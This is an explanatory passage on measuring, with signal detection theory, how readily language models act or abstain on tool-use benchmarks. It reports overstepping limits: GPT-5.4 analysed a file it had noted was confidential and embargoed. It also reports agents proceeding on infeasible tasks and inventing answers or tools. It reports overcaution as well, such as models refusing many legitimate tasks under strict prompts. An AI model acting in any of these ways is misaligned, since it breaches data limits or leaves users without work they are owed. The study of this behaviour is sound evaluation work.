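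## Does the model fail to see the problem, or see it and still say Yes?

GPT-4 answered Yes to 250 of the 455 ToolBench items in which a swapped tool had made the request infeasible. It may have been unable to tell these items from feasible ones, or it may have told them apart fairly well but needed very strong signs of a problem before answering No. A new prompt or cut-off might fix the second fault but not the first. Abstention recall and the scores built on it do not distinguish between the two, but signal detection theory offers a way to separate them.

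### Evidence and threshold

The theory assumes that each item gives the model some evidence that the request is infeasible, and that a single number can represent how much. Infeasible items usually give more evidence than feasible ones, but the two groups overlap. A near miss may give very little, and a feasible request may give a lot if its tool has a confusing description. The model answers No whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold.

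The calculation needs two rates. The hit rate H is the abstention recall under another name, and the false-alarm rate FA is the false-abstention rate. In the simplest version of the theory, the evidence in each group follows a normal curve, and the two curves have the same spread. Then

d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −(z(H) + z(FA)) / 2

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(2.3%) is about −2.

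Sensitivity (d') is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in units of their spread. It is 0 for a model that cannot tell the groups apart, however often it says No. The criterion (c) is the distance from the midpoint between the two centres to the threshold. A positive c means the model is biased against abstaining, and a negative c means it is biased towards abstaining.

For a model that abstains on 80% of infeasible items and 10% of feasible ones, z(H) is 0.84 and z(FA) is −1.28. Its d' is therefore 2.12 and its c is 0.22. If a new prompt lowered c to −0.22 without affecting d', the model would abstain on 90% of the infeasible items and 20% of the feasible ones.

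The sign of c depends on which response the evaluator counts, but d' is the same either way. Here, as in the work of Liu and colleagues, that response is abstention. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) counts acting instead, so a positive c there means that a model is reluctant to act.

### Llama and GPT-4 again

On the ToolBench items with a swapped tool, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4 had nearly the same accuracy, and the other scores disagreed about which was better. Their rates give very different values of d' and c:

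| | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 91.4% | 45.1% |
| False-alarm rate | 46.2% | 0.4% |
| d' | about 1.5 | about 2.5 |
| c | about −0.6 | about 1.4 |

At face value, GPT-4 is much better than Llama at recognising an unsuitable tool but is very reluctant to say No, while Llama says No too readily. On a balanced test, the best accuracy a model can reach by moving its threshold for saying No is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below d'/2. A lower threshold could therefore raise GPT-4's accuracy from 72% to 89%, while a higher one could raise Llama's only from 73% to 77%.

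GPT-4's values depend heavily on its two false abstentions, because z changes quickly near 0% and 100%. With no false abstentions at all, z(FA) would be minus infinity and d' would be infinite. A common remedy, which Dong and colleagues apply to every rate, is to add half a case to each count and one to each total:

H = (hits + ½) / (infeasible items + 1)

FA = (false alarms + ½) / (feasible items + 1)

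This correction lowers GPT-4's d' from 2.50 to 2.42 and barely changes Llama's. It only keeps d' finite, though, and can't make up for the shortage of data. The corrected d' would have been 2.9 with no false abstentions and 2.1 with five. The 95% Wilson interval for a rate of 2 in 455 is 0.1% to 1.6%. That uncertainty alone allows any d' from about 2.0 to 2.9.

The assumption of equal spread is a bigger problem. Infeasible items may well vary more than feasible ones, since some have an obviously wrong tool and others have one that is almost right. If their evidence has a wider spread, a very high threshold inflates d'. If the spread for infeasible items were 1.7 times that for feasible ones, Llama and GPT-4 would be equally good at telling the items apart, and their rates would differ only because they use different thresholds.

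Differences in spread almost this large do occur. Dong and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to act more readily and then tested it on QuestBench, where the model must judge whether a problem contains enough information to be solved. Its d' rose by 0.72, but a measure that does not depend on the threshold hardly changed. The spread for problems with missing information was about 1.4 times that for complete ones. GPT-4's higher d' is therefore only moderate evidence that it recognises unsuitable tools better than Llama does, but the difference in their readiness to abstain is much more certain.

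GPT-4's weakness also depends on what is missing. On the ToolBench items with a deleted detail, its d' was 1.1 and its c was 1.5. Even the best threshold would raise its accuracy only to about 71%. GPT-4 was again biased toward answering Yes, but it was also much worse at detecting the problem. GPT-4o mini had about the same accuracy on these items and a higher F1, but its d' was only 0.7. It appeared slightly better than GPT-4 because it answered No more often.

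### Sensitivity and readiness in agents

Liu and colleagues calculated d' and c for the 17 models they ran as agents in AgentAbstain to test whether the models differ only in how eager they are to act. The values of d' ranged from 0.99 for GPT-4o to 2.06 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the 95% intervals for these two are far apart. If the models differed only in eagerness, their d' values should be about the same. All 17 values of c were positive, though Claude Opus 4.7's was close to zero.

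The false-alarm rate here is the share of feasible tasks on which an agent abstained, so it excludes tasks the agent attempted but got wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 failed 24% of feasible tasks but abstained on only 19% of all feasible tasks. Separating abstentions from mistakes makes d' a better measure of judgement than the pass rates.

The table compares older or smaller models with newer or larger ones from the same developer.

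| Model | Tasks correctly declined | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 52.5% | 1.27 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.0% | 1.32 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.0% | 1.37 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.2% | 1.78 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44.0% | 1.49 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.2% | 2.06 | 0.56 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro declined fewer of the tasks it should have declined than DeepSeek V3.2 did. The two models had nearly the same d', but c was 0.27 higher for V4 Pro (95% interval 0.14 to 0.41). The newer model is about as good at recognising a problem as the older one, but readier to go ahead. Liu and colleagues suggest that training that rewards action could produce this pattern, but they did not test this.

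GPT-5.5 also declined fewer of these tasks than GPT-5.4, even though its higher d' shows that it was better at telling the two kinds of task apart. Its readiness to act rose enough to outweigh that improvement.

These values of c overstate how readily some models act, because stopping without an explanation was not counted as abstaining. Kimi K2.5 has a c of 0.53, but in 38% of the tasks it should have declined, it took no critical action and gave no explanation. Silent stops do not account for the change in DeepSeek, because their share was 18% for the older version and 20% for the newer one.

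Liu and colleagues tested how easily the threshold moves by adding a sentence to three models' instructions, saying they could decline or ask a question if something was missing or unclear. DeepSeek V4 Pro's c fell from 0.76 to 0.38, while its d' barely changed, from 1.32 to 1.35. A longer, stricter instruction also raised d' to 1.80. But Liu and colleagues wrote that instruction with the benchmark's problem categories in mind, so some of the gain may come from telling the model what to look for.

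The strict instruction raised DeepSeek's paired accuracy from 37% to 58%, but it lowered Claude Opus 4.7's from 59% to 51%. Claude's c was already near zero and fell to −0.65, and Claude refused 41% of the tasks it should have carried out. An evaluator who knows c can predict which models such an instruction will help.

Liu and colleagues found that, in tasks where the problem emerges only during the work, it had appeared in a tool result before the agent went wrong in 74% of failures. They conclude that agents mostly fail to comply with a warning rather than fail to notice it. That goes further than the evidence allows, because an agent can receive information without recognising what it means. In one task, location records put a pedestrian at two places about 7 km apart within ten minutes, and none of the models they examined pointed out that this was impossible. Another task provides better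 evidence for their conclusion, because GPT-5.4 remarked that a file was confidential and under embargo and then analysed the contents anyway.

*To Call or Not to Call* (2026) looks for the threshold inside the model by comparing internal activity that favours a tool call with activity that opposes one. When the two were equally strong, the models still leaned towards calling, and they became neutral only when the opposing activity was stronger. This offset looks like a built-in readiness to act, separate from what the model has detected about a particular request. Dong and colleagues point out that the analysis does not measure sensitivity separately and that the offset is meaningful only within one model.

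### Questions with a computed amount of evidence

Ordinary benchmarks give each item a label but don't measure how strongly the evidence favours one answer. Dong and colleagues built a test, FLIPACT, that uses a rule to compute both the label and the strength of the evidence. Its questions are about physical tools such as humidifiers and ice packs rather than software, so it tests the judgement behind a tool call in a much simpler setting.

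Each question describes a situation, gives the goal of returning it to normal, and asks whether using a certain tool is a wise choice. The rule represents the situation as a whole number v, with 0 as the normal state. A room might be at −2 if it is very dry and at +3 if it is dangerously wet. Each tool has a direction δ, which is +1 or −1, and a strength μ from 1 to 3. The evidence score s measures how much closer to normal the tool would bring the situation:

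s = |v| − |v + δμ|

The correct answer is Yes if s is above zero and No otherwise. The questions come largely from sets of four, which cross two tools with two situations:

| | Humidifier (adds 2) | Industrial dehumidifier (removes 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Very dry room (−2) | Moves to 0; score +2; Yes | Moves to −5; score −3; No |
| Dangerously wet room (+3) | Moves to +5; score −2; No | Moves to 0; score +3; Yes |

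All four questions require the same knowledge of what the two tools do and what the room needs. A model that always favors humidifiers, or always favors helping a dry room, will get half of them wrong. The main set has 1,880 questions, with equal numbers of Yes and No answers for every situation. A text classifier given only the wording did no better than chance, so the phrasing does not reveal the answer.

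Language models supplied the direction and strength of each tool, but no model or person wrote the answers. A model from a different family agreed with the recorded strength for only two thirds of a sample, though it was never more than one step off. When Dong and colleagues added errors at about the rate of this disagreement, the models' ranking hardly changed.

They then fitted a logistic curve to each model's answers:

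P(Yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(s − τ)))

The slope a corresponds to d', since a model with a steep curve responds sharply to the evidence. The crossing point τ (tau), the score at which the curve reaches 50%, corresponds to the criterion. The rule switches from No to Yes just above zero, so a model with a positive τ answers Yes less often than it should.

Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-27B respond about equally to the evidence, but Qwen3-32B answers Yes far more often. Their slopes are almost the same, 0.58 and 0.57, but their crossing points are 0.14 and 2.68. According to the fitted curves, Qwen3-32B answers Yes to 75% of the questions with a score of +2 and 22% of those with a score of −2, compared with 40% and 6% for Qwen3.5-27B.

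Dong and colleagues tested 44 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. Sensitivity generally rose with size within a family, for example from 0.34 for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 0.58 for the 32-billion-parameter one. The exception was Qwen3.5, whose 9-billion-parameter version had the highest sensitivity. Size did not reliably predict the crossing point. Two releases of Mistral-Small-24B, which are the same size, had crossing points of +2.18 and −1.10.

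For 21 of the models, run without step-by-step reasoning, the data determined the crossing point well. Eighteen of these were reluctant to act. The median Yes-rates of the 21 models show what the reluctance looks like:

| Evidence score | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median Yes-rate | 14% | 17% | 13% | 40% | 43% | 52% | 46% |

The typical model said Yes to only about half of the helpful actions. Its answers depended on whether a tool pushed in the right direction, but little on how much the tool would help. It also said Yes to many actions with a score of zero, in which the tool pushes the right way but overshoots and leaves the situation no better. Dong and colleagues reversed the questions and found that some models rejected helpful actions mostly because of a bias toward the word No.

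Reasoning before answering improved sensitivity only in models with 4 billion parameters or fewer. It mainly made several larger models more likely to act. For example, Qwen3.5-27B's crossing point fell from 2.67 to 1.57, while its slope fell slightly, from 0.57 to 0.53.

Training showed a similar contrast. Dong and colleagues shifted the thresholds of four models by adding a fixed pattern to their internal activity, then trained unaltered copies to imitate the altered models. The copies became readier to act on FLIPACT and six other benchmarks, with no significant change in FLIPACT sensitivity. Training on the correct answers instead raised FLIPACT accuracy by 17 to 24 points, but the improvement did not reliably carry over to the other benchmarks. It seems much easier to change a model's readiness to act across tasks than its ability to recognise when action is justified.

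### Why c does not travel between benchmarks

Dong and colleagues object to comparing c across ordinary benchmarks because its zero point depends on the items. Zero is the midpoint between the average evidence from infeasible items and the average from feasible ones. Harder infeasible items shift that midpoint, so c changes even if the model keeps the same threshold.

Suppose a model says No when an item gives more than 1.5 units of evidence that the tool cannot be used. The model takes two tests with the same feasible items, which average 0 units with a spread of 1. The infeasible items average 3 units in the first test, where the tools are obviously wrong, and 1 unit in the second, where the tools are almost right.

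| | Obvious mismatches | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 93% | 31% |
| False-alarm rate | 7% | 7% |
| d' | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| c | 0 | 1.0 |

The model appears neutral on one test and strongly reluctant to abstain on the other, although its threshold never moved.

GPT-4 shows a similar pattern on the items with a missing detail. Its c was about 0 on API-Bank but 1.5 on ToolBench. GPT-4 may require more evidence when the descriptions are long and messy, as they are in ToolBench, or the evidence in those items may be weaker. The two values of c don't show which explanation is right. Comparing models on the same items is safer, so the finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro is more ready to act than its predecessor still holds.

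FLIPACT is meant to solve the problem by putting every question on one scale with a fixed boundary, but it only partly succeeds. Since the models' answers depended little on the size of the score, a step from a low Yes-rate to a high one predicted them about as well as the logistic curve did. The crossing point was almost exactly a rescaled c/d' calculated from the labels alone (correlation 0.999). For nine of the 21 models, the Yes-rate did not reach 50% at any score, so their crossing points come from the fitted curve, not from observed answers. Dong and colleagues therefore advise using only the sign and rank of τ.

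They also compared FLIPACT with four other benchmarks, using the 18 models that both sides could measure reliably:

| Benchmark | What the model must judge | Correlation of sensitivity | Correlation of criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | Whether a listed function fits | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| QuestBench | Whether the information is sufficient | 0.69 | −0.02 |
| When2Call | Whether to call, ask, decline or answer | 0.67 | −0.01 |
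| When2Tool | Whether it needs a tool | 0.02 | 0.19 |

Models that were good at telling helpful from harmful actions in FLIPACT also tended to do well on three of the benchmarks. The exception was When2Tool, possibly because it tests whether a tool is necessary rather than whether it would work.

Readiness to act showed no such consistency. The one sizeable correlation, with BFCL, drops to 0.21 when three of the models are excluded. Qwen3.5-9B was among the most reluctant to act in FLIPACT but called tools too readily in When2Call. A developer therefore cannot use a general test to predict how cautious a model will be with a particular set of tools, and has to measure c on items like those the model will meet in use.

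### The probability behind the answer

A Yes or No shows only which side of the threshold an item fell on. Many models can also reveal how close it was, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token before it produces one. Li and colleagues, who also tested whether models know when they need a tool, combined the probabilities of the two answers into a Yes-score:

Yes-score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

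A model that always picks the more likely answer in effect uses a cut-off of 50%. The evaluator can apply any other cut-off to the same scores without running the model again. Suppose three feasible items have Yes-scores of 98%, 95% and 80%, and three infeasible ones have 90%, 70% and 60%. At a cut-off of 50%, the model answers Yes to all six, so its abstention recall is zero. At 75%, it gets five of the six right, because its scores are generally higher for feasible items even though its answers at 50% are all Yes.

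Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every cut-off gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve, or AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen infeasible item has a lower Yes-score than a randomly chosen feasible one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. In the example, the infeasible item has the lower score in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89.

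AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold or assuming equal spreads, so it could settle the comparison between Llama and GPT-4. If the spreads are equal, their d' values imply an AUROC of 0.85 for Llama and 0.96 for GPT-4. If the spreads are unequal and both models lie on the same curve, each has an AUROC of about 0.89. However, a high AUROC shows only that some threshold would work well, and the model may still answer badly at the threshold it uses.

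Yang and colleagues plotted the probability of Yes for GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 on the API-Bank items with a missing detail. GPT-4's probabilities separated the altered items from the originals much better than GPT-3.5-Turbo's did. The models' Yes/No answers show the same difference, with a d' of about 2.5 for GPT-4 and roughly 0.4 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-3.5-Turbo was also biased towards Yes, but changing the probability cut-off could have helped only slightly, because the model mostly failed to detect the missing detail.

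Li and colleagues tested how much a new cut-off helps. They learned the best cut-off from some of their items and applied it to others, as a baseline for MeCo, their own method, which uses the model's internal activity. One of their tasks offers a single tool and doesn't separate whether a tool is needed from whether that tool fits. On this task, with a prompt that included explanations and examples, Llama-3-8B's plain answers were 62% accurate. The learned cut-off raised accuracy to 78%, and MeCo reached 80%. With a shorter prompt, the plain answers were already 80% accurate, and the new cut-off barely improved them. The longer prompt seems to have shifted Llama's threshold much more than it harmed its ability to tell the items apart.

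For a second model, the new cut-off raised accuracy on the same task only from 42% to 45%. That model's Yes-scores ranked the items too poorly for any cut-off to help much.

### When the provider hides the probabilities

Li and colleagues could not calculate the Yes-score for GPT-4-turbo because they had no access to the probabilities it requires. Without those probabilities, an evaluator has only one hit rate and one false-alarm rate for each prompt. These are enough to calculate d' and c if the spreads are equal, but not to check whether they are equal. The worst case is a model that answers Yes to every question, because its answers don't show whether it detected any difference.

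Asking the same question many times and counting the Yes answers gives a rough estimate of the model's probability of saying Yes. But with 20 repeats, the standard error is about 11 percentage points for an item where the model is equally likely to say Yes or No, and items with true probabilities of 99% and 99.9% will usually both get 20 Yes answers out of 20. Those small differences matter most for a model that nearly always says Yes.

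Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, would produce more varied answers, but it changes more than the threshold. Cacioli (2026) tested this in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, using factual questions, three models and 168,000 trials. A higher temperature both shifted the threshold (the "criterion") and increased sensitivity, partly because it changes the answer itself as well as the confidence in it.

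Instructions that ask for more or less caution can supply several points on the curve, provided that sensitivity stays the same. In Liu and colleagues' results, sensitivity was nearly constant for Claude Opus 4.7. Its false-alarm rate rose from 19% to 29% and then 41% as the instructions became stricter, while its d' stayed between 1.73 and 1.79, as equal spreads would produce. Gemini 3 Flash's d' rose from 1.49 to 1.90 under the same instructions, so its three points cannot be treated as one curve.

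## How much do the wording and the answer options change the result?

A model biased toward the word Yes will appear to overuse tools if Yes means going ahead, and to underuse them if the question is reversed so that Yes means holding back. Evaluators can't separate this bias from a real tendency to act by using only one wording, so Dong and colleagues asked their FLIPACT questions, which are about physical tools such as humidifiers, both ways.

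### Reversing the question

The original question asks whether using the tool is a wise choice. Three reversed versions ask whether using it would be unwise, whether the person should avoid it, and whether it is a mistake, so answering No means the person should use the tool. For each version, Dong and colleagues found the crossing point, which is positive if the model is biased against recommending the tool.

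Let θ be the model's real threshold and b its preference for the word No. The preference makes the model look more reluctant in the original question and less reluctant in the reversed one:

original crossing point = θ + b

reversed crossing point = θ − b

θ is therefore half the sum of the two crossing points, and b is half their difference. The table shows three models, with the reversed values averaged over the three versions.

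| Model | Original | Reversed | Threshold θ | Preference for No, b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | +3.07 | −3.41 | −0.17 | +3.24 |
| Qwen3-14B | +2.62 | +1.46 | +2.04 | +0.58 |
| Gemma 2 27B | +2.50 | +3.10 | +2.80 | −0.30 |

All three models look cautious in the original wording. Qwen3.5-27B's caution disappears once its preference for No is removed, while Gemma's grows slightly. Crossing points beyond ±3 lie outside the range of the evidence scores, so only their signs are reliable.

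Of the 16 models that Dong and colleagues tested this way, three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B appeared cautious mostly because they tended to answer No however the question was worded. They said Yes to 15–20% of the questions when asked if the tool was a wise choice, and usually to a similar share when asked if it was unwise or a mistake. Three Gemma models, phi-4 and Mistral-Small-24B were more consistently reluctant to act. They said Yes to 19–36% of the original questions but to 75–90% of the questions about whether the action was unwise or a mistake.

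The other 12 models still had a positive threshold after the correction, but the evidence is weaker for three of them because at least two of the reversed wordings gave no usable curve. As a check, Dong and colleagues applied the method to a model that returns a probability instead of a word. They measured a preference of −0.20 ± 0.24, consistent with the expected value of zero.

Rewording the question mattered much less than reversing it. Dong and colleagues replaced "a wise choice" with five alternatives, such as asking whether the tool was appropriate or whether the models would recommend it. At least 15 of the 16 models remained reluctant under every alternative. The format of the options could matter more. When the models had to choose a letter and No came first, their ranking by sensitivity correlated only 0.58 with their ranking under the original wording, compared with 0.87 or more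 for the other rewordings.

### Why some models lean towards No and others towards Yes

Most of the models that Yang and colleagues tested lean the other way, towards Yes. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they differ in three respects:

- Yang and colleagues ask whether the model can meet a request with an API call now, while FLIPACT asks whether someone else's action is wise.
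- A missing detail in ToolBench is easy to overlook among long API descriptions. FLIPACT questions are a few sentences long and have nothing hidden in them.
- Yang and colleagues' models date from 2023 and 2024, while Dong and colleagues' include releases from 2026.

The difference in models can't fully explain the results, because Llama 3.1 8B appears in both studies. Its published scores imply that it answered Yes to about 56% of the FLIPACT questions and 97% of the ToolBench items with a deleted detail. It barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones in either test, so the gap reflects its tendency to answer Yes to each kind of question, not its ability to answer correctly.

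Yang and colleagues did not reverse their question, so it is unknown how much of the lean towards Yes is a preference for the word. An evaluator could find out by also asking, "Is anything missing that prevents you from addressing the user's request with an API call now?", where Yes means abstain. If sensitivity (d') is about the same under both wordings, the criterion c can be split in the same way as the crossing point, into a threshold for abstaining and a preference for Yes. GPT-4o mini has a c of 1.1 on these items, which means it leans against abstaining. If the reversed question gave a c of −0.9, the threshold would be close to neutral (0.1) and the rest would be a preference for Yes. If it gave +0.9, the threshold would be 1.0, and the model would lean against abstaining under either wording.

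### Worked examples, reasoning and a checklist

Yang and colleagues tried three additions to their basic prompt. One is a set of four worked examples, and another is an instruction to reason briefly before answering. The third, introduced in the 2025 revision, is a checklist called Structured Verification. The model has to state the user's goal, list the data or functions needed, match them to the available APIs, check whether the user has supplied enough information, and then answer.

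The table shows how GPT-4o mini did on the ToolBench items with a deleted detail. The last four columns are reconstructed from accuracy and F1.

| Prompt | Accuracy | F1 | Abstention recall | False-abstention rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 57.57% | 35.18% | 23% | 8% | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Four examples | 55.11% | 25.05% | 15% | 5% | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Reasoning | 58.99% | 64.82% | 75% | 58% | 0.5 | −0.4 |
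| Structured Verification | 75.86% | 79.10% | 91% | 40% | 1.6 | −0.6 |

Reasoning nearly doubled F1 but raised accuracy by less than 1.5 percentage points. The model caught 292 of the 387 infeasible items, up from 89, but it also wrongly refused 222 of the 386 feasible items, up from 30. It gained 203 correct answers and lost 192, so it got only 11 more items right overall. Its d' fell slightly, though the drop is within sampling error. Reasoning made the model much more likely to say No but no better at telling which requests had a missing detail. Its F1 was still below the 66.7% it would have scored by refusing everything.

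Structured Verification also made the model answer No more often, but this time d' more than doubled. The test sets may differ slightly, since the published accuracies are consistent with 773 items for the first three prompts and 812 for the checklist, but 39 extra items are far too few to explain the gain.

One of Yang and colleagues' examples suggests why the checklist helped. A business owner wants to validate a VAT number and look up current VAT rates, but the edit has removed both the number and the country. With the reasoning prompt, GPT-4o mini matched each part of the request to an API and answered Yes without checking the APIs' inputs. With Structured Verification, it listed the inputs, identified both as missing and answered No.

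The same pattern holds for the other five models that Yang and colleagues tested with both prompts. The values below are d' on the ToolBench items with a deleted detail.

| Model | Basic | Reasoning | Structured Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 small | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
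| GPT-4o | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Reasoning barely changed any model's sensitivity. The checklist helped the weaker models most, and the gain for Llama 3.1 70B is within sampling error. Under the checklist's fourth step, the model must conclude that it cannot fulfil the request if a critical detail is missing. The test items contain exactly this fault, so the checklist might help less with faults it doesn't mention.

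Results on the ToolBench items with a swapped tool support that suspicion. Structured Verification lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 77.7% to 69.6% and GPT-4o's from 76.5% to 71.1%. Both models refused about 49% of the feasible requests. A model told to look for missing details may find them even when nothing essential is missing, perhaps by treating optional inputs as required.

Reasoning can improve sensitivity in other settings. On the API-Bank items with a deleted detail, it raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 77% to 87%. The model's d' under the basic prompt was about 1.6, which would allow an accuracy of only about 79% even with the best threshold, so the model must have become better at spotting the missing detail. API-Bank's descriptions are shorter and tidier than ToolBench's, which may make brief reasoning more useful.

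The four examples shifted the models' thresholds for answering No in different directions. On the ToolBench items with a deleted detail, they raised GPT-4's accuracy from 57% to 66% and its F1 from 27% to 56%. Its d' stayed at 1.1, so the whole gain came from answering No more often. Llama 3.1 70B answered No less often. Its abstention recall fell from 85% to 64% and its false-abstention rate from 42% to 18%, again with almost no change in d'. Claude 3 Haiku's correct abstentions fell from 70 to two. An evaluator who reports only each model's best prompt may therefore be comparing thresholds that happen to suit the test.

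### A correction to GPT-4's sensitivity

Phi-3 small's scores with the basic prompt, an accuracy of 54.84% and an F1 of 14.55%, are possible only if at most 446 of the 910 swapped-tool items (49%) were infeasible. GPT-4 must then have refused at least 11 feasible requests, rather than the two that an even split would imply.

That small change lowers GPT-4's d' on these items from 2.5 to at most about 1.9, and Llama 3.1 70B's d' is at least about 1.6, so the two models may be about equally good at recognising an unsuitable tool. They still differ greatly in how readily they abstain. If 446 items were infeasible, c is about 1.0 for GPT-4 and −0.7 for Llama.

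### System prompts and safety refusals

A larger experiment on a different kind of abstention also found that prompts mostly move the threshold. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) studied whether models refuse unsafe requests without refusing safe ones. They kept the requests fixed and varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Their prompts set eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing or asking for clarification. Each priority had a vague version, an explicit version and a third that was explicit and also said what to do when in doubt.

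Across 13 models, after accounting for the model and the level of clarity, the priority in the prompt explained 29% of the remaining variation in the criterion but only 8% of that in d'. The average criterion fell from 0.55 with prompts that favoured answering to 0.30 with prompts that favoured refusing, and it fell for every model. At a d' of 2.4, a model would go from refusing 74% of unsafe requests and 4% of safe ones to refusing 82% and 7%.

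Prompts that spelled out the rules more clearly made models more likely to refuse, lowering the criterion from 0.51 to 0.44 and then 0.36. Average d', which measures how well the models told safe requests from unsafe ones, did not change significantly (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41).

These results may not carry over to tools. Structured Verification seems to help because it prompts the model to check a fact, such as whether a password is missing, whereas deciding whether a request is unsafe is partly a matter of judgement. Gupta and Tanwisuth also tested the three newest commercial models on only 28 to 30 requests each. A small language model labelled the replies, and on a sample of 105 from those three models, the final labels matched a human rater's only 69% of the time.

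### Four replies instead of two

The four possible replies in When2Call, the benchmark by Ross and colleagues, show what a model would do instead of calling a tool. The benchmark has 3,652 items:

| Correct reply | Items |
|---|---|
| Tool call | 1,295 |
| Request for more information | 1,062 |
| Statement that it cannot answer | 1,295 |
| Direct answer | 0 |

Each tool-call item is an unchanged question from BFCL. For the second group, a language model rewrote the question to leave out one required detail. For the third, it wrote a related question that the tools can't answer. The second group is smaller because Ross and colleagues used only tools with at least two required inputs. If a tool had only one, removing it could leave a question with no specifics, such as "What is the current stock price?"

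A direct answer never counts as correct, because every question is meant to need a tool. But Ross and colleagues checked 50 of the unanswerable questions by hand and found that three could be partly answered without a tool.

The model does not write a reply or pick a letter. Ross and colleagues calculate how probable the model finds the text of each reply and count the most probable one as its choice. This avoids effects of the order of the options, but longer texts are less probable simply because they contain more tokens. A common remedy is to divide by length:

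score = (sum of the log-probabilities of the reply's tokens) / (length of the reply in bytes)

Suppose that a 40-byte reply has a total log-probability of −30 and a 100-byte reply has one of −50. The shorter reply has the higher total, but the longer one has the higher score per byte (−0.50 versus −0.75). Correcting for length can therefore have a large effect on accuracy. Llama 3.1 70B chose correctly on 37.8% of the items in its published table of choices, which apparently uses the totals, and on 46.1% after the correction.

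The other models that Ross and colleagues had not trained scored between 43% and 54% on the length-corrected measure, against 25% for guessing. Larger models were not reliably better. For example, Qwen 2.5 scored 50.9% with 7 billion parameters and 49.2% with 72 billion. Training on pairs of better and worse replies raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 49.1% to 70.0%. This training barely changed the score for correct calls on BFCL, unlike the ordinary fine-tuning of their smaller model.

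Some items list no tools, so choosing a tool call means inventing a tool. Ross and colleagues call the share of such choices the tool hallucination rate. It was 67% for Llama 3.1 8B, 21% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 1.2% for the trained 8-billion-parameter model. The rate is based on 258 items, and a model that never chooses a tool call would get a perfect 0%.

### A macro F1 that includes an impossible answer

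Ross and colleagues also report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each reply. Their published tables of choices show that the average includes the direct answer, even though it is never correct. For the trained 8-billion-parameter model, the F1 scores are:

- tool call: 74.8%
- request for information: 63.6%
- statement that it cannot answer: 71.1%
- direct answer: 0%

The average score across all four replies is 52.4%, which matches the published figure. Averaging only the three replies that can be correct gives 69.9%. When the fourth reply, answering directly, is included, no model can score above 75%. But some common software drops a class that appears in neither the labels nor the model's choices, so a model that never answers directly could score up to 100%.

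Llama 3.1 70B's published score doesn't fit this calculation. The main results list a macro F1 of 37.8%, but the model's table of choices gives 17.6%. The published figure equals the model's plain accuracy, so it is probably a mistake. It made the model look better than every other model Ross and colleagues had not trained themselves.

The problem also affects the comparison with commercial models, whose token probabilities were not available. Ross and colleagues let these models write their own replies and used GPT-4 Turbo to sort the replies into the four types. The test had 100 items for each of the three types that could be correct. GPT-4 Turbo itself scored 64.3% on accuracy and 64.6% on F1. At that accuracy, an F1 averaged over all four types could not exceed 58.7%, so the reported F1 must leave out the direct answer.

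Ross and colleagues conclude that the GPT-4 models did better than the smaller models the team had trained, but the F1 scores they compare were calculated in different ways. When the same judge sorted its replies, the trained 8-billion-parameter model scored 66.1%, slightly above GPT-4 Turbo.

### What two options conceal

Reducing the When2Call choices to two, calling a tool or not, shows what a yes/no test would miss. The middle column below counts only items where the model also chose the right reply, either asking for the missing detail or saying it could not answer.

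| Model | No call when none is right | Right reply when none is right | No call when one is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13% | 4% | 0.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63% | 30% | 17% |
| xLAM 7B | 73% | 34% | 42% |
| 8B model before training on When2Call | 46% | 21% | 3% |
| 8B model after preference training | 85% | 65% | 23% |

Qwen 2.5 7B withheld the call on 63% of the items where it should have, but gave the right reply on fewer than half of those. Its main weakness was questions that its tools could not answer. Of 1,295 such questions, it asked for more information on 645, made up an answer on 119, and said that it could not answer on only 78. A yes/no test would count all 842 of these replies as correct abstentions, including the invented answers.

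The extra options also shift the c that random guessing produces. A model that picks at random among the four replies avoids the tool call 75% of the time, whether or not a call is right. Its d' is zero, but its c is −0.67, which looks like a strong bias toward abstaining. Dong and colleagues note that reducing several replies to two adds an offset of this kind, so c from When2Call cannot be compared with c from a yes/no test.

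Whether four answer options make a test better depends on its purpose. A developer who only wants to prevent impossible payments may not care whether the model asks a question or declines. But if the model will talk to customers, asking for a detail that cannot help is a fault, and a yes/no score doesn't show it.

### Replies that are neither Yes nor No

Models don't always answer in the requested form, so evaluators need a rule for handling replies that don't follow it. When testing models on FLIPACT without step-by-step reasoning, Dong and colleagues limited each reply to eight tokens and took the first standalone "yes" or "no" as the answer. They excluded replies with neither word, but no model in the main test had more than one such reply.

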